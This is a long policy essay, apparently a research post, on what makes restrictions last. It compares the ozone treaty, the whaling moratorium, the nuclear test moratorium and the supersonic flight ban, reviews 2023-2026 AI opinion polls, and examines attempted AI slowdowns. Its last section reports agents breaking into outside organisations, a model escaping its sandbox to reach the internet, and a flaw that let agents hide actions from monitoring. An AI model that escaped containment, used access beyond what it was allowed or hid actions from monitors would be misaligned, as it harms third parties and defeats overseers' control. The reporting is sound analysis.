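By then the original reason had weakened for at least one species. The commission's own scientists had concluded that minke whales could withstand some commercial hunting, but the commission refused to act on the finding. The chairman of its scientific committee resigned in 1993, and news agencies reported his complaint that a body set up to manage whaling had no workable procedure for doing so. The ban stayed even though the evidence of danger had weakened, which suggests that many governments were no longer voting on whale numbers. They also cared about cruelty. The British environment ministry's statement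 *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel".

Public attention seems to have faded in at least one member country without ending the moratorium. Antigua and Barbuda has repeatedly proposed steps towards lifting it. Presseportal's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports a 2026 poll in which 64% of the country's citizens opposed commercial whaling, but 68% did not know that their government supported it. A conservation trust commissioned the poll, so the wording may have favoured its side. Asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan, the country's commissioner cited over $200 million in Japanese aid across two decades and asked whether that was wrong. The government could act against its voters' views while they weren't paying attention, but it could not win the support of three quarters of the commission.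 Its latest resolution was dropped on the last day of the October 2026 meeting, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

The groups that lost from the whaling moratorium were also weak. Japan ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and eats about 5,000 tons now, according to WAMC. Most of that fall came before the moratorium, as whales became scarce and other meat became cheaper. Only 1% to 2% of Norwegians eat whale regularly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reports that Iceland cancelled its 2024 and 2025 hunts partly because whaling was not profitable enough.

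The whaling convention lets a government opt out of a rule by lodging an objection, so the countries that most wanted to hunt did not need to repeal the moratorium. Norway objected and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan left the commission and resumed in 2019. American law deterred some governments from opting out, since a country that undermined the commission could lose at least half its fishing allocation in American waters. The moratorium may have lasted partly because its strongest opponents could get out of it. Killing a few hundred whales a year doesn't much endanger other countries, but an AI pause with the same opt-out could fail completely if one country used it.

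### Nuclear tests: the law lapsed and the moratorium held

The current American moratorium on nuclear testing began with a 1992 law that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes as a temporary, unilateral measure. The law allowed a limited number of tests until September 1996, but President Clinton never used this allowance. After that date, the provision now in the U.S. Code as *Testing of nuclear weapons* bars the United States from testing underground unless a foreign state conducts a test, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". A Senate text from August 1992, printed in the Congressional Record, had no such exception.

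The US legal prohibition on nuclear testing ended when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, less than two years after it took full effect. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States still did not test, so a legal default against testing can't explain why the moratorium held for most of the time it has lasted.

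A substitute for nuclear testing probably explains more of why the moratorium lasted. The US government paid its weapons laboratories to check ageing warheads with computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories had carried out 17 of these experiments by June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). They stood to lose the most from the moratorium, and this programme gave them money and difficult work.

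The United States also had a selfish reason to abstain from nuclear testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would learn more from a new round. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for Defense News expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. An AI pause would not help the leading country keep its lead unless its rivals stopped too.

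Fallout from open-air nuclear tests helped bring about the 1963 treaty that moved testing underground. For decades after that, most people saw no sign of the danger. But the stigma against testing grew, and no country except North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

In autumn 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found the instruction unclear because a different department tests warheads and later statements by senior officials did not clarify it. On September 30, 2026, the agency that maintains American warheads announced an underground explosion in Nevada, but it had used chemical explosives, and the purpose was to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S.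 Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the work to allegations that China is testing secretly. Similar suspicions about the Soviet Union helped weaken the 1958 moratorium.

### Supersonic flight: the losers came back

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%, and the share who thought they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%. The physicist William Shurcliff started a campaign against supersonic airliners in 1967. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

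Once the ban was in force, few Americans heard a sonic boom from a civil aircraft, so they no longer experienced the harm that had justified it. By the 2020s, most of the population had been born after the Oklahoma City boom tests. But for decades hardly anybody had reason to press for repeal, because ordinary jets were a tolerable substitute, though about half as fast, and no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell. That changed when start-ups such as Boom Supersonic began developing new designs. Boom's test aircraft flew faster than sound in February 2025 without sending a boom to the ground.

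In June 2025, President Trump's order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The FAA published a proposal on July 2, 2026, seven months late, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The target for a final rule is mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*. The House had already passed a similar bill in March. Its sponsor, Troy Nehls, promoted it as a way to keep up with foreign adversaries, according to his office's *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026).

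In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA writes that the original concerns about booms "remain true today" and proposes to allow a flight only if the pressure it adds at the ground stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times that limit. In its 1973 rule, the FAA anticipated that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, so the new rule, if finalised as proposed, would preserve the ban's purpose and would not count as a reversal.

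Pressure for the change came from the industry and its allies in government, as Wilson's table would predict. Between August 11 and 28, 2025, the FAA held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. There is no sign that the public had forgotten the booms and wanted faster flights. The FAA estimates that the change would save the government and companies together only about $2.4 million in paperwork, not counting the value of faster travel.

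### What the cases can separate

| | Substitute | Danger people could watch | Losers | Legal default | Stigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone treaty | Strong | Ozone hole, every spring | Weak, since CFC makers sold replacements | Kept the rule | Slight |
| Whaling moratorium | Strong | Whale numbers, which improved for some species | Weak | Kept the rule | Strong |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Simulation and small experiments | Almost none | Compensated | Lapsed in 1998 | Strong |
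| Supersonic ban | Ordinary jets | None after 1973 | Weak until recently | Kept the rule | Slight |

Of the restrictions that lasted, only the ozone treaty had a visible danger that kept recurring, so a restriction can last without one. A visible danger also doesn't guarantee that a restriction will last. Americans could read about radioactive strontium in milk before the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which still ended within three years. The moratorium that began in 1992, with no fallout to fear, has lasted more than thirty years. The Cold War had ended by then, so the comparison can't show what made the second moratorium last. The supersonic ban lasted without stigma, and the nuclear case shows that a restriction can outlast its legal default.

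All four cases had both substitutes and weak losers, so we can't use them to separate the effects of the two. They may not even be separate causes, since a company that can sell a replacement loses little, and a customer who can buy one has little to complain about. Weak opposition can also be a result of a restriction as well as a reason it lasts. A ban on supersonic flight, for example, helped ensure that no supersonic industry existed to oppose it. The cases fit the view that visible losses threaten a restriction more than fading attention does. But strong opponents don't always win quickly, since the offshore drilling ban lasted for more than 25 years even though the oil companies that lost from it were rich and organised throughout.

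An AI pause would impose losses on some of the most powerful groups affected by any restriction discussed here. Its designers can't do much about that, and they can't create a stigma by law, but they can influence what people lose, what would end the pause, and whether it continues or lapses if nobody acts.

### Leaving existing models in use

The Montreal Protocol limited the manufacture of CFCs but let people keep their old refrigerators. The halt on training that Peter Barnett proposes would likewise let people keep using existing AI models.

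The objection is that using existing models can become dangerous too. Developers can often get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each problem, so it might gain dangerous abilities without any new training. Governments would then have to monitor how people used it. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few can run it, so monitoring use would be far harder than monitoring training. But he thinks dangerous amounts of computation might still require large data centres that inspectors already monitor. A later pause would leave more capable models in use.

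Under this design, AI companies would also keep the means to oppose the pause, because they would still earn money from existing models and could spend some of it on lobbying. The whaling industry, by contrast, shrank until few people depended on it.

### Publishing the conditions for lifting

Supporters of a conditional pause wanted developers to know in advance what they had to show to resume. A published condition gives supporters an answer when people ask how long the pause will last, and makes it easier to tell an agreed ending from a reversal. The FAA's 0.11-pound limit is a good example because compliance can be measured with a microphone on the ground.

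No comparable measurement exists for advanced AI. Barnett writes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it is hard to convert a score into a level of risk. A condition for ending a pause that was precise enough to check might therefore have little to do with danger, and developers could train their systems to pass it. One that did capture the danger might be too vague to settle arguments, or so demanding that the pause never ended.

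Publishing a condition also creates an obligation to honour it. The whaling commission asked its scientists whether hunting could be sustainable, then disregarded their answer on minke whales. Japanese and Norwegian officials cited the science when they attacked the commission. If developers met the published conditions for lifting an AI pause and the government then changed them, even supporters of the pause might share the developers' grievance.

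### Exempting narrow scientific and medical systems

Barnett would allow some training runs during a pause, such as small ones or those in narrow, safe fields. An exemption for medical research could reduce what patients lose in a pause and deprive AI companies of their most sympathetic allies. The Montreal Protocol made a similar exemption for people with asthma, who could keep buying inhalers that contained CFCs until manufacturers had replacements. American sales of the most common kind ended in 2008.

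An inspector can weigh the gas in an inhaler, but it would be much harder to tell a narrow biology model from a general one by monitoring chips. A medical model would not necessarily be safe, since one that designs medicines might also help someone design a poison. Exemptions can also be misused. Japan killed whales for decades under the whaling convention's exemption for scientific research, and Caron cites residents of a Japanese whaling village who observed that meat from the research catch ended up in expensive Tokyo restaurants. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. AI companies would have at least as much reason to call a commercial model medical as Japan had to call its whaling scientific.

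### Requiring a vote to end the pause

The offshore drilling ban needed renewal every year, and it lapsed when Congress left it out of a stopgap budget. An AI pause could instead stay in force until legislators voted to end it.

Whether a pause expires unless renewed or lasts until repealed matters most when people stop paying attention. In an imaginary legislature of 100 members, 45 still support a pause, 35 oppose it and 20 no longer care enough to vote. A pause that needs 51 votes to renew would end, even though most members don't oppose it, while one that needs 51 votes to repeal would continue.

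A default can also slow a determined president. By the FAA's timetable, repealing the supersonic ban will take about two years from the president's order, because the agency must publish a proposal, take comments and justify its final rule. A similar delay would give supporters of an AI pause time to organise, but a president who had imposed the pause by executive order could probably revoke it in a day.

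A high threshold can also stop a rule from being improved. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that in October 2026 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Because training keeps getting cheaper, an AI pause would need frequent tightening, and it would soon be useless if a minority could block every change. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem because a two-thirds majority can tighten its existing controls for every member.

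The more serious objection, which underlies Matthew Barnett's fear of an indefinite pause, is that a rule too hard to lift could outlast the reason for it. Suppose support in the imaginary legislature fell to 30 and opposition rose to 60. The 60 opponents could end the pause if repeal required 51 votes, but not if it required 75, even if they were right that researchers had learned to control the systems.

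## AI opinion surveys, 2023 to 2026

Surveys of American opinion about AI began before the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Concern seems to have eased for about two years after the letter and then returned. By 2026 Americans were about as worried as they had been in 2023, and more worried on some questions.

The most reliable evidence comes from polls that repeated a question word for word, because a small change in wording can shift the results more than two years of news does.

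### Questions that pollsters repeated

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,232 American adults who took the survey in late 2021 with 1,169 others who answered the same questions in April and May 2023. The share who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%, and the share who thought it may harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

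The second wave came only weeks after the pause letter, but ChatGPT had also appeared since the first wave, so the survey can't show how much the letter contributed. Because the 2023 interviews ended in July, they measure opinion while the alarm was fresh.

The drop in concern about AI after 2023 looks like the fading that people expect during a pause, although there was no pause. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. AI systems improved throughout those years, so concern did not simply rise with capability, contrary to what some supporters of a conditional pause had expected.

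The makeup of the worried group had also changed by 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The national figure ended one point lower than it started, so older adults as a group must have been less negative than in 2023.

Every day since April 18, 2024, Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has paid 11 Americans to say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". He scores the answers from −3 to +3. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) analyses the 8,551 answers he had collected by the end of May 2026. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily samples to 0.46 in the last 30.

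Jones's best-fitting pair of straight lines shows support rising by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then falling by about 0.98 points a year, so the decline between those dates was not steady. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and the date of the turn is uncertain by several weeks. But Gallup, which asked a different question of a different sample, also found less concern in 2025 than in the years on either side.

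Jones recruits from an online panel, and only about 5% of his respondents were 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Older people in his data support AI development more than younger people do, and the gap has grown, so his series probably exaggerates how far the country has turned against AI since 2025. Even in this sample, the average respondent in May 2026 still slightly favoured further development.

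Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Because the April 2025 poll took place when concern was near its lowest, these rises probably overstate the change since the pause letter. Some of the new pessimists may also have had no opinion before, since the share with no opinion on the harm question fell from 18% to 11%.

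In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 63% of registered voters said they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, which reduces the risk that the results changed only because different people were asked. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

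Individuals changed their answers even though those totals stayed steady. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. A majority for regulation can therefore last for months while some supporters leave and others join, and those supporters may hold the view less firmly than the total suggests.

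| Source | What people were asked about | Earlier result | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Jones | Support for further development, from −3 to +3 | 0.99 in spring 2024 | 0.46 in May 2026 |
| Balara | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% in late 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
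| Quinnipiac University | Government not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% in early 2026 | 68% in summer 2026 |

These questions measure how people feel about AI and its regulation, but none of them mentions a pause. Someone can think AI does more harm than good without wanting anyone to stop training it.

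The surveys also offer evidence on whether using AI makes people less worried, as thousands of uneventful vaccinations did for Weber's doctor. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that use changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that pessimism grew, so if use did reassure people, other things worried them more.

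### Polls that asked about slowing down

Questions about a pause or the pace of AI are more relevant here, but most were asked in only one poll, and their wording differs.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 American adults conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2025. The pollsters told respondents that some experts wanted a "temporary pause" on work towards AI that does most tasks better than people, to last until regulation was stronger. 67% were in favour (36% strongly), 16% were against and 17% were not sure.

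Every part of that wording encourages support for a pause. The question attributes the idea to experts, makes it temporary, limits it to systems more capable than people and mentions no drawbacks. It fairly describes what many campaigners want, and the result suggests that a pause could begin with comfortable majority support. But the result is a poor guide to how people would answer after a year of hearing opposing arguments.

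A year later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and some were optimistic about scientific advances. Jones's respondents seem similar, since they became less keen on further development but on average still slightly favoured it.

Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, but not to stop, might accept a one-year pause as a way to slow it down. If the pause lasted five years, she might conclude that it had become a stop and withdraw her support, even though she had not forgotten the danger or noticed any lost benefits.

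The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (AP-NORC, 2026). The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

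In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% had said "too fast". The seven-point difference between the two figures does not establish a fall over the summer, because YouGov recruits volunteers to an online panel, NORC selects its panel at random, and the two organisations ask different questions beforehand. Measuring a change would require a second poll from one of them.

Similar poll results can also reflect different concerns. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), about 60% of registered voters said in January that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, close to AP-NORC's 64% for its *development*. A halt on training would not directly affect use. A parent who objects to chatbots in her child's school might support a pause when she hears of it, then lose interest when the chatbots stay.

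AIMS shows how much a single word can change survey answers when people have no settled opinion. In one of its 2023 samples, 46% agreed that physically damaging robots or AIs without their consent is wrong. In another sample, 65% agreed when the statement specified *sentient* robots and AIs.

People may also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the same 2023 sample, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of people agreed with both. A few may have had a consistent view, such as that humans will use a fully controlled AI to destroy each other. More likely, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which would inflate support for both a pause and its repeal.

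### Questions that mention a cost

Fox News came closest to asking people to weigh slowing down against its drawbacks. In December 2025, its pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development of AI, to manage potential risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose careful development and 20% chose rapid development.

Mentioning China did not produce a majority for speed. But the careful option is a weak demand, since hardly any AI company would describe its own development as careless. The question also offered no middle choice. In Fox's January poll, about 60% thought AI use was moving too quickly and 30% thought the pace was right. If all of the first group and two thirds of the second preferred care to speed, 80% would choose care, and a quarter of them would think the pace was already right.

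AP-NORC asked people how important various goals were for the government's AI policy, without making them choose among the goals. About 80% said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Most said the same about growing the economy, about half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. At least about 30% of adults must therefore have rated both control and innovation that highly, and both supporters and opponents of a pause could appeal to them.

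None of these pollsters described the benefits lost in a slowdown to only half of a sample, which would have shown how much support falls when people are told about them. If the effect were as large as the average in the experiments on opportunity cost neglect, Verasight's 67% would drop to about 59%, still a majority. This guess could easily be wrong, because a pause would delay medicines and products that people may value more than an unspecified alternative use of their money.

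Annenberg's survey shows which benefits people would believe they had lost because of an AI pause. It asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on each of 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in 12 of them.

| Area | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
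| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| American competition with China | 5% | 43% |

Medicine is the exception. Most Americans, including 72% of heavy AI users, expected AI to help discover new drugs, while fewer than one in five expected it to bring growth. An AI company campaigning against a pause would therefore start with more people on its side if it promised new drugs rather than growth. This fits the history of restrictions on drugs and viruses, in which patients and medical researchers won the first exceptions. It also makes an exemption for medical research look more useful to supporters of a pause, since the pause would no longer threaten the one benefit that most people believe in.

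The China figure is harder to interpret because some people may have meant that AI would weaken America's position, and others that it would make the rivalry worse. On either reading, few people seem to have expected AI to help, and 30% were not sure. People might feel differently if China were releasing better models during an American pause.

Belief in AI's medical benefits also depends on how pollsters describe them. In March 2026, within weeks of Annenberg's question about medical research, Quinnipiac asked about "health care", and Americans split almost evenly, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm. Annenberg let people say the effects would balance out and Quinnipiac did not, but the difference in subject probably mattered too. "Health care" may have made people think of a chatbot replacing their doctor, while Annenberg's word "discoveries"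 may have made them think of a cure. A campaign against a pause would therefore emphasize medical discoveries rather than health care.

### How much AI matters to voters

All of this concerns the direction of opinion. Measuring salience requires different questions, and the figures are far lower.

In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people who voted in November, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In an AP-NORC survey mentioned in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

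The NBC exit poll seems to contradict this, because 56% of its voters gave data centres a large role in their vote. But reports differ on what the figure means. Reason's article says that a majority called data centres either crucial or a major factor, but its subheading calls them "a top issue". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that they were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll but not the most crucial issue. American television networks have often shared a single exit poll, so the NBC and CBS figures may come from the same interviews, in which case neither would confirm the other.

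Voters can call every issue on a list a major factor, but they can name only one as the most important. The 3% and 56% figures are both plausible if many voters disliked data centres and considered that when voting, but cared more about prices. Reason's author thinks the two concerns overlap, since people mainly fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills. He also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, but suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

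The same gap appears when people explain why they oppose data centres. Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% accepted electricity costs as one of theirs. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when a research team asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain their views in their own words, only 10% mentioned utility bills. People accept many more concerns than they raise themselves. In AIMS, 72% agreed in 2023 that the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world, but that is weak evidence of how many would have named it unprompted.

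The more serious problem for a pause is that the AI issue with the most political weight isn't mainly about dangerous AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the year before September 2026. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while views on regulation and on AI's overall effect barely changed.

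The two attitudes are related. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to having one nearby. Still, a halt on training would probably reduce the number of new data centres that companies want to build. If fewer towns faced a proposed site, fewer voters would become angry about the AI issue they notice most. A successful pause could therefore lose supporters who had never thought much about catastrophe.

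### Parties and trust

Opinion has also divided by party, which could shorten a pause. In Jones's data, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on whether their party is in charge. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

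If Jones is right, a change of government could move millions of people towards or away from a pause without any news about AI. If a Democratic president imposed a pause, it might lose Republican supporters on the first day. A pause imposed by a Republican president might reassure Republicans but lead Democrats to suspect that it favoured the president's friends. However, Jones based this on only one change of government, and the gap may have other causes.

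Some of the partisan division may be shallow. Even among Republicans, 58% told Annenberg in the summer of 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% in the spring. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Either party could therefore take up a pause, but neither would damage its reputation much by dropping it.

### Why these polls can't refute the claim

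Public concern about AI returned after 2025, which is evidence against the view that it can only decline. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a pause undermines its own support, because almost none of the conditions that would cause that loss of support were present from 2023 to 2026.

The 67% who favoured a pause in Verasight's survey had not had to give anything up, because no pause was in force. Californians could likewise oppose offshore drilling without giving up much while petrol was cheap. The survey answers don't show how respondents would react to a foreign model that American companies were not allowed to match.

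Reminders of the danger also kept coming. When AP-NORC did its interviews in late September 2026, a series of security incidents had been in the news, and leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were themselves calling for a slowdown. That was probably close to the most favorable time to measure support for a pause. A poll from that month may be like one on offshore drilling in June 2010, when alarm about the Gulf oil spill had not yet faded.

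AI kept improving, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of Americans said it was developing faster than they had expected. A pause would remove that source of surprise, although people would keep discovering what existing models could do.

The dip between 2023 and 2025 may be a better guide to a pause than the recovery is. In that period the share who saw more harm than good fell by nine points, though there was no official pause to reassure people or make them resent lost benefits. If support for a pause fell by as much over two quiet years, it would drop from 67% to 58% and remain a majority, but a pause that began with 55% support would lose its majority. However, companies kept releasing new products between 2023 and 2025, and some of those may have won people over. Fewer such products would appear during a pause, so support might fall less.

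A better test would track both whether people support a pause and how important they consider the issue, from before the pause until well into it. In October 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,381 registered voters an open question about the most important issue. Repeating that question during a pause would show whether attention was fading even while stated support held steady. If support fell mainly among people who expected medical benefits, and their fear of AI stayed the same, visible lost benefits would explain the drop better than fading attention to danger.

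These surveys polled only the general public. The officials and company leaders who could end a pause are too few to show up in a sample of 1,000 adults, and they have their own reasons for the positions they take in public. Their actions once a slowdown starts to cost them money are better evidence than their answers in an interview.

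## AI slowdowns that were tried, 2023 to 2026

AI companies first had a chance to slow down together in March 2023, when an open letter asked them to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

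Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the open letter calling for a pause lacked technical detail about what should stop. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, though by November the company was working on it. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the letter asked only because its next large training run was not due. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched a rival developer, xAI, in July 2023.

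Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the letter, told the Guardian six months later that many company leaders privately wanted a pause but felt unable to pause alone. Public alarm about AI was high in those months, so competition explains the lack of a pause much better than fading concern does.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

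Anthropic had not publicly invoked the pledge in more than two years, so no pause ended in February. But the change shows what its leaders expected to lose by pausing. Competition is the obvious explanation, because the new condition is about rivals, and polls suggest that public concern about AI was rising at the time.

A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym defends this kind of reasoning with illustrative numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would make the world less safe, even though a 20% chance of disaster is alarming. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it. If two developers each believe they are the more careful one, both will continue, and at least one is wrong.

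Anthropic still delayed releasing a model after it dropped the pledge, though training could continue. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, cites Amodei's statement that the company withheld Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The delay fits the revised policy, since a company with a lead can wait without falling behind.

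### Three pauses after security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 18, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped the training that prepares models for release. That stop lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

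OpenAI had said on August 7 that it was pausing internal work that did not meet its new, stricter controls. The work presumably met those controls by the time it restarted, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to wait. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it lifted the last hold.

Whatever OpenAI fixed in August did not prevent another incident. Twenty-three days after that hold ended, on September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on October 1. Some reports date the incident to September 2, but only September 20 fits an 11-day pause.

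OpenAI gave more detail about this restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the defences were sound. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

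The best explanation for the end of the September pause is still that OpenAI had completed the repair. The pause lasted eleven days, which is too short for anyone to forget why training had stopped, and OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity. As part of that review, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Competition may have affected how much repair the company thought was enough. OpenAI set its own conditions, as the biologists at Asilomar did, but unlike them it also decided alone whether it had met them.

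Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The rest of its training could continue, so the pause disrupted its work less than OpenAI's did and put less pressure on the company to end it early. This pause, too, most likely ended because the problems had been fixed, but there is less public detail to support that explanation.

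| Slowdown | Reason for stopping | How it ended | Best explanation of the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to February 2026 | None, since Anthropic never publicly invoked it | Anthropic removed the pledge | Competition |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents had broken into another company | Last hold lifted on August 28, after stricter controls | Partial repair, possibly hurried by a product launch |
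| Anthropic's riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Models had breached three organisations during tests | Ended after several weeks | Probably repair |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model had reached the internet | Resumed on October 1 after security fixes | Repair, by the company's own account |

These pauses are a reasonable test of whether competition puts companies that hold back at a disadvantage. They provide little evidence about whether concern fades, because each of the three in 2026 followed an incident and ended within weeks, while the incident was still fresh. Company leaders seem to have become more concerned over the same months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that developers must improve it more slowly.

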